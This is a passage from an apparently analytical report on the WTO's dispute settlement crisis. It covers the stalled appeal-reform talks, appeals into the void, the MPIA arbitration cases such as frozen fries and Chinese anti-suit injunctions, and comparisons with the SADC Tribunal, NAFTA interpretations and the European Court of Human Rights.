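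About a week after the draft appeared, Guatemala reportedly dismissed Molina. The news report *DSB chair moves to restart DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026) includes an allegation from unnamed people that Washington had pressed Guatemala to stop his work. The United States, however, had said in its July 2023 paper that it would support him. Ministers met in Abu Dhabi days later. Their decision, *Dispute Settlement Reform* (WTO, 2024), took note of the work, kept the 2024 deadline and told officials to continue, particularly on appeals.

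### Ways to limit an appeal

Usha Dwarka-Canabady, the ambassador of Mauritius, took over the reform talks in the spring of 2024 with six co-convenors. They held roughly 170 hours of plenary technical meetings over about six months, according to eTrade for all's *General Council Chair welcomes "significant progress" in dispute settlement reform talks*. Their confidential tables, quoted in Kanth's *Dispute settlement reform talks leave enforcement function ineffectual* (2024), contain the most detailed attempt to keep appeals while reducing the appeal tribunal's powers.

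The proposal that progressed furthest was a test of "material impact on implementation". At the start of an appeal, adjudicators would assume that each claim of legal error was valid and ask whether correcting the error would materially change what the losing government had to do. They would hear only the claims that passed. After deciding one claim, they would apply the test again to the next and drop it if it no longer passed.

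Mexico's main claim in its *Stainless Steel* appeal would have passed the test. The panel had allowed simple zeroing in yearly reviews, and reversing that finding would have required the United States to change how it calculated duties. The Appellate Body could therefore still have prohibited the practice. Mexico also claimed that the panel had breached its duty by ignoring earlier rulings. Adjudicators would have had to drop that claim because, once zeroing was prohibited, a finding on it would not have changed what the United States had to do. They would then have had no occasion to write the passage on "cogent reasons".

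Some members thought the test pointless because any panel finding could affect implementation. Others worried that some errors could not be corrected. For example, if a panel finds that a duty breaks two rules, and the importer loses its appeal on the first, a mistake about the second will stand. The co-convenors replied in their tables that, under Molina's rule on precedent, such a mistake would bind no later panel.

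A second idea was to require permission to appeal. The appellant would have to show that it had raised the error when the panel circulated its draft, and that its claim had "a real prospect of success". The co-convenors noted that whoever granted permission might have to consult past decisions to judge those prospects. In *Stainless Steel*, Mexico's prospects were good because the Appellate Body had already ruled against zeroing, so the permission test would have reintroduced precedent.

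Narrower standards of review would have changed far more. The Appellate Body's existing practice was to give no deference to a panel's legal interpretation. One proposal would have let it reverse an interpretation only if it was "clearly erroneous" or "plainly unreasonable". Another would have required it to decide first whether the panel's interpretation was permissible, and to consider the appellant's only if the panel's was not. A still narrower version would have limited appeals to misconduct, serious breaches of procedure and panels that exceeded their powers.

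An appeal tribunal that applied the permissibility test in good faith could well have upheld the panels that accepted zeroing in yearly reviews. But the test would have protected whatever a panel decided, whereas Article 17.6(ii) protects the importing country's reading. It would equally have protected the *Bed Linen* panel's ruling against zeroing. Exporters from two countries could have received opposite rulings on the same American practice, depending on who sat on their panels. The appeal tribunal would still have decided which readings were permissible.

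Many members rejected these standards because they wanted an appeal that could correct ordinary legal errors. Members came closer to agreeing that an appeal tribunal could intervene on questions of fact only for an "egregious" error visible in the panel's record, such as a serious distortion of the evidence, and could not review the meaning of national law.

The tables also included a stronger interim review, the stage at which a panel shows the parties its draft. This would give panels a better chance to correct mistakes before issuing the final report, which might make some appeals unnecessary. It would help with an arithmetic error or an overlooked argument. It would have done little about zeroing, because the panel in *Stainless Steel* knew what the Appellate Body had held and disagreed with it.

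*"Short shrift" given to core issues in reform of dispute settlement system* (Kanth, 2024) describes other proposals, which would change how long a losing member has to comply. The period could begin when the loser files its appeal instead of after the ruling, or a loser that accepted the panel report could get more time. Either change would make appealing merely to cause delay less attractive. Some members replied that a government could hardly rewrite a law while it was still contesting the need to change it, and that anti-dumping authorities need time to redo an investigation.

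In December 2024 the General Council's chair, Petter Ølberg of Norway, reported draft text on the material-impact test, the standard for reviewing facts, interim review and deadlines. The draft text did not cover deference to panels on legal interpretation, which might have reversed the result on zeroing. Members had not agreed whether the appeal tribunal should be a standing body. Ølberg acknowledged that most members thought "the key features of the current system" served them best (Kanth, 2026, *DSB chair calls "in-person" meeting to kick-start DSS reform talks*).

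### Back to information sessions

Members missed the 2024 deadline, and the technical work largely stopped in 2025. Ministers next met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. They spent a day discussing WTO reform, with "no meaningful outcome", according to *WTO reform talks from 2022* (Trade β Blog, 2026), a timeline by the trade writers Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe.

In May the DSB's new chair, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil, proposed to take stock of the 2024 texts. The following month he asked members whether they still wanted the material-impact test and how they wanted to proceed on appeals. The European Union said in *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (EEAS, 2026) that the work should resume "when the conditions are ripe". Britain had already accepted in May that a functioning system need not mean a return to the old one.

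By September members had agreed they needed to relearn the system's history, its trends and the different ways of resolving disputes, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026). The wider talks on WTO reform exclude dispute settlement and run on four other tracks. An information session on 27 October covered alternatives to litigation and ways of making panel reports final. At the October DSB meeting, the United States objected to the chair summarising what members had said. A third session, on poorer countries' access to the system, followed the DSB meeting of 24 November, the latest the WTO had reported.

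Making panel reports final would help the American position on zeroing more than any text drafted since 2019. Had they been final, the panel rulings that accepted zeroing in yearly reviews would have stood, and Mexico could not have appealed. Other panels' rulings in favor of exporters would also have stood, and the WTO would have had no way to reconcile the conflicting rulings. Pairs of governments can already agree not to appeal, as Indonesia and Taiwan did in 2019. Ji, in *From confrontation to coexistence*, suggests letting members opt out of appeals as a compromise between governments that want a second stage and those that do not. Abolishing appeals for everyone would require amending the DSU, which any member could block.

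### Why no text was enough

WTO members had no shared aim in the talks after 2019. Most treated limits on appeals as a concession to get the Appellate Body back. The United States told the DSB in December 2024 that it was not working to restore the Appellate Body as it had been, and by May 2026 it doubted that even a reformed system was viable. Other governments could not know which concession would end the blockade, or whether any would, so they had little reason to accept further limits on appeals they valued.

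The consensus rule let one government block the proposals, but voting would not have solved the problem. Kaushik and Mann point out that members could adopt some of Molina's provisions as authoritative interpretations or procedural changes, but would need consensus for those that amended the DSU. Even if three quarters of the members had outvoted the United States on the provisions that did not need consensus and given the Appellate Body new instructions, the United States could still have kept the tribunal's seats empty.

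The American doubt that new wording would restrain the Appellate Body is harder to dismiss. Every limit on the Appellate Body was written in an agreement, and the Appellate Body had the final say on what those agreements meant. It had found a power to review facts in one general phrase and the demand for "cogent reasons" in another. *The Way the AB Has Approached WTO Case Law Is Not Helping* (Regulating for Globalization, 2019) objects that the DSB had given it no mandate to bind panels with the "cogent reasons" demand. The later drafts depended on words such as "necessary", "persuasive", "material" and "egregious", which an interpreter inclined to read its powers broadly can also read broadly.

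But some limits need very little interpretation. If an appeal lapses on day 91, anyone can check a calendar to see whether the tribunal has met its deadline. Stewart's version of this rule had a bad side effect, but members could have avoided it by letting the panel report take effect with all its usual consequences. Such rules work for dates and page counts. Nobody has found an equivalent for overreach, because deciding whether a ruling added an obligation requires someone to interpret the agreement again. A different body could do this, such as Molina's working group, but that group's members would have been governments with a stake in the answer.

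The United States overstated its case when it predicted that new wording would change nothing. No tribunal ever had to apply Walker's draft, and a tribunal that had nearly ceased to exist might have taken a warning from the whole membership seriously. The frozen fries dispute suggests that the choice of arbitrators can matter more than the wording of a clause, since the arbitrators there gave Article 17.6(ii) more effect without any change to its text.

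With all seven seats empty, the United States could vet every new member and reject any who thought of themselves as judges of an international court, but other influences on the members would remain. Mohamadieh, drawing on research by the trade scholars Joost Pauwelyn and Krzysztof Pelc, links the Appellate Body's long and ambitious rulings partly to its permanent staff, who wrote detailed memos on each case before the members met and regularly drafted the reports. New members would also inherit more than two decades of rulings, and most of the governments appearing before them would expect those rulings to count.

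## Disputes without a final appeal: unheard appeals and substitute arbitration

Governments can still bring complaints to the WTO, and panels still decide them. Since December 2019, however, a losing government has been able to stop a panel report from taking effect by appealing to the empty Appellate Body. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. Under Article 16.4 of the DSU, the report cannot take effect until the appeal ends, however long that takes.

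Being able to appeal when no one can hear the appeal mostly helps the government defending a complaint. If that government loses, it can block the panel report by appealing, whereas a losing complainant gains little from an appeal because nobody can reverse the panel.

### American tax credits and Indonesian nickel

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gives tax credits to clean-energy projects, with a bonus for those that use only American steel and iron and enough American manufactured components. The required share of components rises from 40 per cent to 55 per cent by 2027. China complained to the WTO in March 2024 (DS623). Naidu (2026) recounts in *Into the Void* that the United States did not contest that the bonuses broke the rules against local-content subsidies and discrimination against imports. Its only defence was the GATT exception for measures that protect public morals. It argued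 that unfair, non-market competition offends American moral standards.

The panel rejected this defence on 30 January 2026. Cabinet members and senators had promoted the law as strengthening energy security, supply chains and manufacturing, and had not described it in moral terms. Projects built with foreign steel still received the basic credit, which would be strange if the steel were morally objectionable. The steel rule also excluded steel from Japan, Canada and the European Union, while the rule on components allowed some Chinese parts.

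According to ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*, the panel recommended that the United States withdraw the bonuses by 1 October 2026. The United States appealed in late February, and the DSB's chair took the report off the agenda, so the October date never became legally binding.

Naidu quotes Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, who thought the United States would have had a more plausible defence under the GATT exceptions for conserving natural resources and protecting health. He thought the Trump administration would rather lose than defend Biden's climate policy. Naidu adds that the quality of a defence matters less when a government can block the ruling anyway. That may be true, but the administration's dislike of the law might have led to a weak defence even with a working Appellate Body.

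Indonesia used the same method against the European Union. It had banned exports of nickel ore, which is used in stainless steel and batteries, so that companies would process the ore in Indonesia. The European Union won a panel ruling against the ban in November 2022, and Indonesia appealed the following month.

Three years later, this time it was the European Union that appealed to the paralysed Appellate Body, on 21 November 2025, after a panel ruled in October against its duties on Indonesian stainless steel. The dispute was partly about whether a government may impose countervailing duties on Indonesian goods because of subsidies from China. EU officials said in *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026) that the panel had made serious legal errors and that they did not expect other panels to rely on its findings. They also said they had repeatedly offered Indonesia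 arbitration in place of an appeal, but Indonesia had complained in its own notice of appeal that the EU had made no such offer.

In 2021 the European Union amended its trade enforcement rules through Regulation 2021/167 to respond to such appeals. The European Commission, its executive, can now impose trade sanctions when a panel has ruled in the Union's favour and the other government appeals into the void without agreeing to arbitration. In July 2023 the Commission opened a public consultation on using this power against Indonesia over its nickel restrictions. In February 2026 European officials were still telling the DSB that Indonesia's appeal was blocking a final resolution.

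The regulation is hard to reconcile with the DSU, which forbids members to retaliate without the DSB's authorisation. The European Union relies instead on general international law, which allows a state to take proportionate countermeasures against another state's breach. But an appeal would decide whether there has been a breach. The regulation treats a panel's unreviewed ruling as sufficient, although the European Union refused to accept one in the stainless steel case. The European Union's best answer is that it was willing to arbitrate.

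### What the counts show

In *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, Pahis (2024) counted 25 panel reports from 2020 to the end of 2022. Parties appealed 18 of them into the void and two to arbitration, and did not appeal the other five. Losing respondents filed 17 of the 18 appeals into the void. The United States filed eight and India three.

| | Before 2020 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| New complaints a year | About 24 | About 7 in 2020 to 2022; at least 12 in 2025 |
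| Share of panel reports appealed | About 90 per cent in the last years | 80 per cent in 2020 to 2022 |
| Appeals nobody could hear | | 18 filed in 2020 to 2022; at least 34 in all by February 2026 |

Governments did not appeal more often than before, but their appeals now went unheard. Agreeing in advance to arbitrate appeals seems to matter, since respondents appealed in only two of the five disputes where the parties had done so. The sample is small, but it suggests that governments appeal into the void partly to gain time, and not only because they think the panel was wrong.

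Pahis's count stops at the end of 2022. According to the Wikipedia article *Appellate Body*, the WTO had counted 32 panel rulings appealed into the void by April 2025, 11 of them in cases against the United States. The European appeal over stainless steel and the American one over tax credits bring the total to at least 34.

New complaints recovered a little in 2025. *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) attributes six of that year's complaints to the Trump administration's tariffs. The WTO numbers disputes in order, and its 2025 disputes include at least numbers 632 to 643. Brazil's complaint about American tariffs, which the two governments discussed in September 2026, is number 646, so the rise did not continue into 2026. Members have filed a little over 50 complaints since the start of 2020, about eight a year.

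Some reports are neither adopted nor appealed. In April 2023 a panel ruled for Taiwan against Indian tariffs on technology goods. *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the two governments asked the DSB to postpone considering the report for the ninth time, until 27 October. China and Türkiye have also sought to postpone a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles, and the WTO reports that the DSB agreed in November to wait until 17 December. Both pairs say they are still looking for a solution. Postponement keeps the ruling available as a bargaining tool, because the loser might appeal into the void if the winner forced a decision.

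These figures are weak evidence about compliance. A government may drop a measure for its own reasons while a dispute is under way. Congress ended the electric-car tax credit, one of the measures China had challenged in DS623, and China withdrew that part of its complaint. A government may also fail to comply after the DSB adopts a report. The DSB adopted rulings against European restrictions on palm-oil fuels, and the Commission changed the rules in April 2026. The European Union's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting* (2026) reports that the European Parliament objected to the changes on 8 July. The new rules therefore could not take effect as planned.

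The figures also leave out complaints that governments never filed because they expected the other side to block a ruling. Pahis thinks the risk of a blocked ruling almost certainly explains part of the fall in new complaints. But 14 of the 22 complaints from 2020 to 2022 involved at least one government that had not joined the main arbitration arrangement, so the risk did not deter everyone.

Brazil has proposed that members make a political commitment not to appeal into the void. Such a commitment would not require amending the DSU, but no one could enforce it. It would also have required the European Union, a leading supporter of arbitration, to accept its loss in the stainless steel dispute without appeal.

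### Whether the system can manage without appeals

Robert Howse, a law professor at New York University, made the best-known case that the damage is tolerable. In *Unappealable but not Unappealing* (2023), he pointed out that governments kept bringing complaints even after it was clear that President Biden would not restore the Appellate Body. He took this as a sign that they had confidence in panels.

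Howse also read the panel reports issued since 2019 and found that panels still followed the Appellate Body's earlier rulings, with small variations. In a dispute over Costa Rica's restrictions on Mexican avocados, for example, the panel began by summarising how the Appellate Body had reviewed food-safety measures. Governments rarely asked panels to reconsider even the more controversial rulings. The outcome disappointed Americans who had hoped the blockade would free panels from this case law.

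Howse's third argument is that the old system did not guarantee compliance either. The European Union kept its restrictions on hormone-treated beef and its banana rules for years despite retaliation. Antigua won a case over internet gambling and got permission to suspend American intellectual property rights, but never found a way to use that permission. Most trade still took place under WTO tariff commitments, and Howse thought members had more urgent problems than the missing appeal.

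The evidence best supports Howse's claim that the case law has survived. It is weaker on confidence, because governments can file complaints for other reasons, such as showing voters that they are acting or gaining leverage in talks. Pahis's figures also show about a third as many new complaints as before. The comparison with the beef and bananas cases overlooks the fact that the winners there could retaliate lawfully, whereas China could not do so over the tax credits.

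Howse's description of world trade is also out of date. In February 2026 the United States imposed a temporary 10 per cent surcharge on nearly all imports. A working Appellate Body might not have prevented that, since any ruling would have come years later. Howse made the same point about pandemic export restrictions, which is a good reason not to blame every breakdown in the trading system on the lack of a working appeal.

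### How substitute arbitration works

Other governments have set up a substitute for appeals among themselves. Article 25 of the DSU allows two members to settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. The award does not need the DSB's adoption, so no member can block it there. The normal rules on compliance and retaliation still apply.

In April 2020 the European Union and 18 other members used this article to create the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), set out in WTO's *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020). The arrangement is only a statement of intent. The two governments in each dispute become bound by signing an arbitration agreement, which they should do within 60 days of the panel's establishment, before either knows who will win. Pahis points out that such agreements are harder to reach once one government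 has a ruling it wants to escape.

The procedure also prevents parties from appealing into the void. The panel gives its final report to the parties before circulating it to all members. A party that wants to appeal must ask the panel at that stage to suspend its work, and then has 20 days to file the appeal with the arbitrators. The panel does not circulate its report in the way that would allow an ordinary appeal. If neither party goes to arbitration, the DSB can adopt the report by reverse consensus, because both parties have agreed in advance not to appeal.

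Three arbitrators hear each case, chosen by rotation from a standing pool of ten. Each participating member may nominate one candidate for the pool. A committee made up of the WTO's Director-General and the chairs of its main councils screens the nominees, and the participants choose the pool by consensus. The participants were meant to renew part of the pool periodically from 2022, but did not do so until June 2025. According to *MPIA Update* (2025), they then drew five of the ten arbitrators by lot, reappointed one and replaced the other four.

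One participant could in principle block a new pool of arbitrators, as the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body. It would have less reason to, because it can leave the MPIA by notifying the DSB. Leaving would not let it escape a case it is losing, because arbitration agreements it has already signed remain in force.

Several rules respond to American complaints about the Appellate Body:

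| American complaint | Rule for the arbitrators |
|---|---|
| Late reports | They should finish within 90 days, and may extend this only if the parties agree |
| Rulings the dispute did not need | They may address only issues that the parties raised and that are necessary to resolve the dispute |
| Review of facts | They hear only questions of law, and may suggest that a party drop its claims about how the panel assessed the facts |
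| Precedent | No limit; the text calls consistency "of significant value", and arbitrators may discuss a case with the whole pool |

The arrangement has no penalty for late awards. Its founders kept the Appellate Body's approach to precedent, which they valued and the United States disliked. They also wanted the arbitrators' legal staff to be separate from the WTO secretariat. In the first two appeals, one of them outside the MPIA, the legal advisers still came from the secretariat, but officials chose them case by case and excluded anyone who had worked on the dispute.

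Cambodia joined the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) in September 2026, bringing the total to 62 WTO members, including the European Union's 27 states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The article puts their share of world trade at 60.4 per cent. China, Japan, Canada, Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom belong, but the United States, India, Indonesia, Korea and Türkiye do not. The MPIA applies only when both parties to a dispute belong, so it covers less trade than the 60.4 per cent figure suggests if that figure is the members' combined share of world trade, as it seems to be.

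### Turkish medicines

By the end of 2025, arbitrators had decided three appeals, one of them outside the MPIA. In that case, the European Union had challenged Turkish rules that favoured medicines made in Türkiye. Türkiye had not joined the MPIA, but in 2022 it agreed to arbitrate the appeal.

Unusually, Türkiye was also suing the European Union over limits on steel imports, so each government had one case to defend and one to enforce. Each therefore had a reason to want appeals that worked. They linked the two cases. If both went to appeal, two former Appellate Body members and one MPIA arbitrator would hear one case, chosen at random, and one former member and two MPIA arbitrators would hear the other. Neither government appealed in the steel case.

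Türkiye argued that its rules fell under the GATT exception for government purchasing and were necessary to protect health. The arbitrators rejected both defences in July 2022, 90 days after the appeal. Howse thinks they followed the Appellate Body's approach to government purchasing but softened some of its formalism. He also thinks the arbitrators and the Appellate Body were probably too reluctant to accept health as a reason for requiring local production.

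### Frozen fries and the deference rule

The first appeal under the MPIA concerned Colombia's anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. It gave the arbitrators a chance to reconsider Article 17.6(ii), the clause that protects any "permissible" reading of the Anti-Dumping Agreement.

An industry that asks for an anti-dumping investigation must give evidence of the product's normal value. Under Article 5.2(iii), this means prices in the exporter's home market or, "where appropriate", prices in a third country. Colombia's potato growers submitted prices for sales to the United Kingdom without explaining why they had not used Belgian, German or Dutch prices. The Colombian authority opened an investigation anyway. Colombia argued that the agreement gave applicants a "free choice" between the two kinds of price.

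The panel followed the Appellate Body's method. It first interpreted the provision itself and then asked whether this had produced more than one permissible reading. In the *Colombia – Frozen Fries* award of December 2022, the arbitrators instead began with Colombia's reading and asked whether someone using the customary rules of interpretation could have reached it, even if the arbitrators would have chosen another.

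They argued that the neighboring clause, Article 17.6(i), requires panels to accept an authority's unbiased findings of fact even if they would have reached different ones, so it made sense to defer on law as well. Interpretation, they said, usually involves "weighing, balancing, and choice", and competent readers can disagree in good faith. The negotiators had also agreed to consider after three years whether the same standard should apply to other WTO agreements, which would make little sense if the clause on legal interpretation merely repeated the ordinary rules.

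Colombia still lost on this point. The words "where appropriate" apply to third-country prices but not to home prices, so the authority had to examine whether the British prices were suitable. Colombia replied that the words meant that a stricter ranking of prices, found elsewhere in the agreement, did not apply at this early stage. The arbitrators answered that the drafters could have achieved that by leaving the words out, and that a reading that gave the phrase no effect was not permissible.

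Under this test, the Appellate Body would probably have had to accept zeroing in yearly reviews. Several panels had read the rules as the United States did, and one Appellate Body member had acknowledged serious arguments on both sides. But the arbitrators did not say how strong a reading must be, only that some readings lack the necessary "solidness or analytical support". A tribunal that disliked a national method could use those words to reject it.

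Pahis objects that the new approach does not fit the text. Article 17.6(ii) first requires the panel to interpret the agreement, and then protects a national measure "where the panel finds" more than one permissible reading. That order suggests the panel should begin with its own interpretation. Pahis also argues that the arbitrators did not follow their own method, because they rejected Colombia's reading only after deciding for themselves what "where appropriate" required. Howse, by contrast, thinks they handled Article 17.6(ii) better than the Appellate Body had.

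Pahis also says the arbitrators could have left the interpretation of Article 17.6(ii) open, and this criticism is harder to answer. Colombia would have lost under either method, and it had not appealed against the panel's approach to the clause. The arbitrators' defence is that both parties agreed at the hearing that the clause had to guide the review. Even so, their rules limited them to necessary issues, and they gave a general interpretation that did not affect the result, which is what the United States had accused the Appellate Body of doing.

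The United States did not object to this one. USTR's *U.S. Third Party Executive Summary* (2025), from a later stage of the same dispute, quotes the arbitrators' reasoning with approval, even though the United States had refused to join the arrangement under which they ruled.

The arbitrators issued their award 74 days after Colombia appealed, within the 90-day deadline. Before the appeal, they had asked the parties to limit their claims and leave out complaints about how the panel assessed the facts, and Colombia agreed. The arbitrators had also received the panel's report almost three weeks before the 90 days began. The duties affected only about €19.3 million of exports a year, so the case does not show that arbitrators could meet the deadline in a larger dispute, such as one over aircraft subsidies.

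Compliance took much longer. In October 2025 a panel found that Colombia's first attempt to comply still broke the rules. Colombia revoked the duties on 11 March 2026, more than three years after the award and about eight years after it first imposed them. According to the European Commission's *Access to Colombia's frozen fries market restored for EU exporters* (2026), this was the first MPIA dispute to end in full compliance.

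### Chinese patent courts and a new charge of overreach

The second MPIA appeal involved much larger interests. Phones need patented technology to work on 4G or 5G networks. The patent owners usually promise to license it on fair terms, but they and the phone makers often disagree about what is fair. In several such disputes, Chinese courts issued anti-suit injunctions, which barred patent owners from suing or enforcing judgments in other countries, and threatened daily fines if they disobeyed.

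The European Union argued that the orders broke the WTO's intellectual property agreement (TRIPS). The panel found that China had an unwritten policy of issuing such orders and had failed to publish one important decision, but it rejected the main European claims. It read Article 1.1 of TRIPS, under which members "shall give effect to" the agreement, as covering only what each member does in its own territory.

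In July 2025 the arbitrators reversed the panel on this point. They held that a member must also not frustrate how other members' patent systems work. Reading Article 1.1 together with the article on patent owners' rights, they concluded that China's policy prevented owners from using their foreign patents and negotiating licences. They rejected two other European claims about enforcement procedures and upheld the panel's finding on the unpublished decision.

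South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) argues that the arbitrators expanded Article 1.1 beyond its text. The European Union had relied on that article only to support its claims about patent rights, but according to the paper, the arbitrators used it as an independent source of obligations. The South Centre fears that governments could use this new obligation to challenge public-interest measures because of their effects on patents abroad.

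Miyaoka (2025), a lawyer writing in Japanese for a study group on WTO rulings, finds the interpretation defensible. Miyaoka accepts that critics may accuse the arbitrators of adding to the text, but reasons that if every member must put the agreement into effect at home, it is not illogical to infer that no member may actively obstruct another in doing so. The same argument had divided governments over zeroing. In this case, the agreement does not mention the disputed practice, and the arbitrators inferred a limit on it from a general provision. The rules that set deadlines and confine arbitrators to necessary issues did not prevent this, because the arbitrators had to decide whether Article 1.1 covered the practice in order to resolve the dispute.

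The award formally binds only China and the European Union. *Thoughts on the WTO Arbitration Panel's Award* (2025), a post on the patent law blog Comparative Patent Remedies, opens with the question of what weight the award has for anyone else. The next dispute may partly answer that question. In February 2026 the European Union requested a panel on the power of Chinese courts to set worldwide royalty rates without both companies' consent, again arguing that this interferes with patents granted elsewhere. China blocked that first request, but it could not block a second.

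### What remains of a final interpreter

The Appellate Body's past interpretations have kept much of their authority, even though it can no longer reverse panels that ignore them. Panels and governments still need a common starting point, and the old rulings provide one. The blockade also prevented the Appellate Body from revising its interpretations, so its readings of "public body" and most of its rulings on zeroing remain the usual reference. Panels and arbitrators can depart from them, as the *Frozen Fries* arbitrators did, but they cannot replace an old reading for all WTO members.

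Arbitrators can now correct a panel and end a dispute only if both governments consent. MPIA members consent in advance, and the fries and patent cases show that arbitrators can then reverse a panel or get a losing government to comply eventually. Other governments can agree case by case. Indonesia and the European Union did so in June 2026, when they provided for appeal arbitration in any further proceedings over palm-oil fuels, according to the European Union's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting* (2026). Indonesia had already won that case and wanted the ruling enforced, so it had a stronger interest in a binding result than it had over nickel.

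The WTO has lost the means to settle new questions for all its members. For example, governments disagree about whether one country's subsidies can count as another's. The United States and the European Union think the stainless steel panel answered this wrongly, China defends the answer, and the ruling has no legal force. The panel's reading of the public morals exception is in the same position. That exception is in Article XX, and European officials told the DSB that "there is only one Article XX in the GATT". Two sets of arbitrators could still interpret the article differently in disputes between different governments, and no tribunal would have the authority to choose between their interpretations.

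## Other tribunals that states resisted, and what made the difference

The Appellate Body may have stopped working because of American power or a badly drafted appointment rule, rather than anything common to tribunals with the final word. Three other conflicts help separate these explanations. Southern African governments closed a regional court after it ruled against Zimbabwe, the three NAFTA governments overruled their arbitrators, and European governments have put pressure on the European Court of Human Rights for more than a decade without closing it.

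### The court that ruled against Zimbabwe

The Southern African Development Community (SADC) is a regional bloc founded by treaty in 1992. A protocol of 2000 provided for a tribunal that individuals as well as states could use, according to a timeline by the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria (2017). *The Role of the SADC Tribunal in Promoting Human Rights* reports that the tribunal decided its first case in 2007 and has not functioned since 2010.

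The best-known case before the Southern African Development Community (SADC) Tribunal was about Zimbabwe's seizure of farms. From 2000, the government evicted more than 3,000 commercial farmers, most of them white, to give their land to people who had none. In 2005 it amended the constitution so that it could take farms without due process. Mike Campbell's farming company and 78 other applicants sued. On 28 November 2008 the tribunal ordered Zimbabwe to stop the programme, which it found racially discriminatory, and to compensate the farmers.

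The SADC Treaty has no list of individual rights. Article 4(c) commits members to "human rights, democracy and the rule of law" as a principle, which the tribunal treated as a duty a farmer could enforce. Moyo (2009), in *Defending human rights and the rule of law by the SADC Tribunal*, calls the ruling groundbreaking but its reasoning on jurisdiction superficial. Governments therefore had a reasonable argument that the tribunal had overreached. Zimbabwe went further and denied that the tribunal had any authority over it. An independent review in 2011 rejected this and concluded that the tribunal had a clear legal basis.

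Zimbabwe refused to comply, and the tribunal referred the matter to the region's heads of state. Human Rights Watch (2011) argued that they should have suspended Zimbabwe's membership or imposed other sanctions. At their August 2010 summit they instead ordered a review of the tribunal and stopped it from taking new cases. They were unwilling to face the political consequences of expelling or suspending Zimbabwe, according to Global Issues' *Southern Africa* (2011). IAReporter's *Southern African governments move to rein in international tribunal* reports that they also decided not to renominate or replace judges whose terms ran out. The SADC leaders acted together, but the United States acted alone when it began doing much the same to the Appellate Body seven years later.

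SADC leaders extended the tribunal's suspension in May 2011, and four of its judges wrote a letter of protest. Mail & Guardian's *SADC leaders slammed over tribunal shutdown* (2011) reports that observers saw South Africa's justice minister, Jeff Radebe, as helping to dismantle the tribunal. Analysts told the newspaper that South Africa made concessions to keep the region united, and that its government had some sympathy for land redistribution.

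In 2014 the leaders adopted a new protocol under which only states could bring cases. This is the best evidence that they were protecting themselves as well as Zimbabwe, because the protocol protected every government in the region from claims by its own citizens. They could have spared Zimbabwe by leaving one judgment unenforced.

South African courts recognised the *Campbell* ruling, and the farmers had Zimbabwean government property in Cape Town seized. Zimbabwe's High Court refused to enforce the ruling. In December 2018 South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the country's president had acted unlawfully by joining the tribunal's suspension and signing the new protocol, but by then the tribunal had been closed for eight years.

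### Three trade ministers overrule their arbitrators

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between Canada, Mexico and the United States took effect in 1994. It let a company from one country seek damages from another member's government before three arbitrators chosen for that case. Article 1105 promised investors treatment in accordance with international law, including "fair and equitable treatment", but did not define fairness.

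Pope & Talbot, a timber company with headquarters in Oregon and sawmills in British Columbia, sued over Canada's export quotas for lumber. The arbitrators rejected most of the claim, but on 10 April 2001 they ruled that Canada had broken Article 1105 by how its officials treated the company after it sued. The officials had reviewed its quota figures, insisted on doing so in Canada although the company kept its records elsewhere, and put it to unnecessary expense. The arbitrators read the article as requiring fairness in addition to what international law already required, so an investor did not have to show that officials had behaved outrageously.

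Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA* puts the damages at only US$407,646 plus interest. The governments worried more about how later arbitrators would use the interpretation. Mexico and Canada had both lost other cases under Article 1105, and the United States was defending several. In one of these, a Canadian methanol producer sought about US$970 million because California had banned a petrol additive.

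NAFTA let the three trade ministers, meeting as the Free Trade Commission, adopt interpretations that bound arbitrators. They did so on 31 July 2001, less than four months after the award. The NAFTA Free Trade Commission (2001) declared that Article 1105 guarantees only the minimum treatment of foreigners under customary international law, the law that develops from what states consistently do because they believe they must. It also said that fair and equitable treatment adds nothing to that minimum, and that a breach of some other rule does not establish a breach of Article 1105.

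The Pope & Talbot arbitrators had not yet set the damages when three governments, including Canada, the defendant, narrowed the standard. In the NAFTA Arbitral Tribunal's *Award in Respect of Damages* (2002), the arbitrators pointed out that custom is only one source of international law and that Article 1105 does not contain the word "customary". They said that if they had to choose, they would call the ministers' notes an amendment rather than an interpretation, and an amendment would have needed approval under each country's own legal procedures. They decided they did not have to, because the officials' behaviour breached the narrower standard too.

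The United States had made the same objection in 1999 to Europe's request for an interpretation under the WTO's Article IX:2. In a June 2002 submission, the US Department of State (2002) took the opposite position, arguing that NAFTA did not authorise arbitrators to disregard the Commission. Brower, in *Why the FTC Notes of Interpretation Constitute a Partial Amendment*, sides partly with the arbitrators and notes that few on either side had supported their view with detailed analysis.

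Both positions have an uncomfortable consequence. If arbitrators can reject a binding interpretation by calling it an amendment, they keep the final word, but if they can't, governments can take away an investor's rights halfway through a case and call the change an interpretation.

Later arbitrators mostly accepted the notes, which shifted disputes from what was fair to what customary international law required, but arbitrators still decided the answer. The *Mondev* tribunal (2002) held that customary protection had grown since the 1920s, while the *Glamis Gold* tribunal (2009) required a state's conduct to be egregious and shocking before finding a breach. Investors kept bringing claims until the governments replaced NAFTA in 2020 with an agreement that ended such claims between Canada and the United States.

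The ministers could act quickly partly because there were only three of them and partly because no government had gained from the award. The companies that had gained had no vote in the Commission.

### Pressure on the Strasbourg court

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights to the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Individuals bring most of its cases. The Court treats the Convention as a "living instrument" whose meaning changes with social conditions, so it openly does something close to what the United States accused the Appellate Body of doing.

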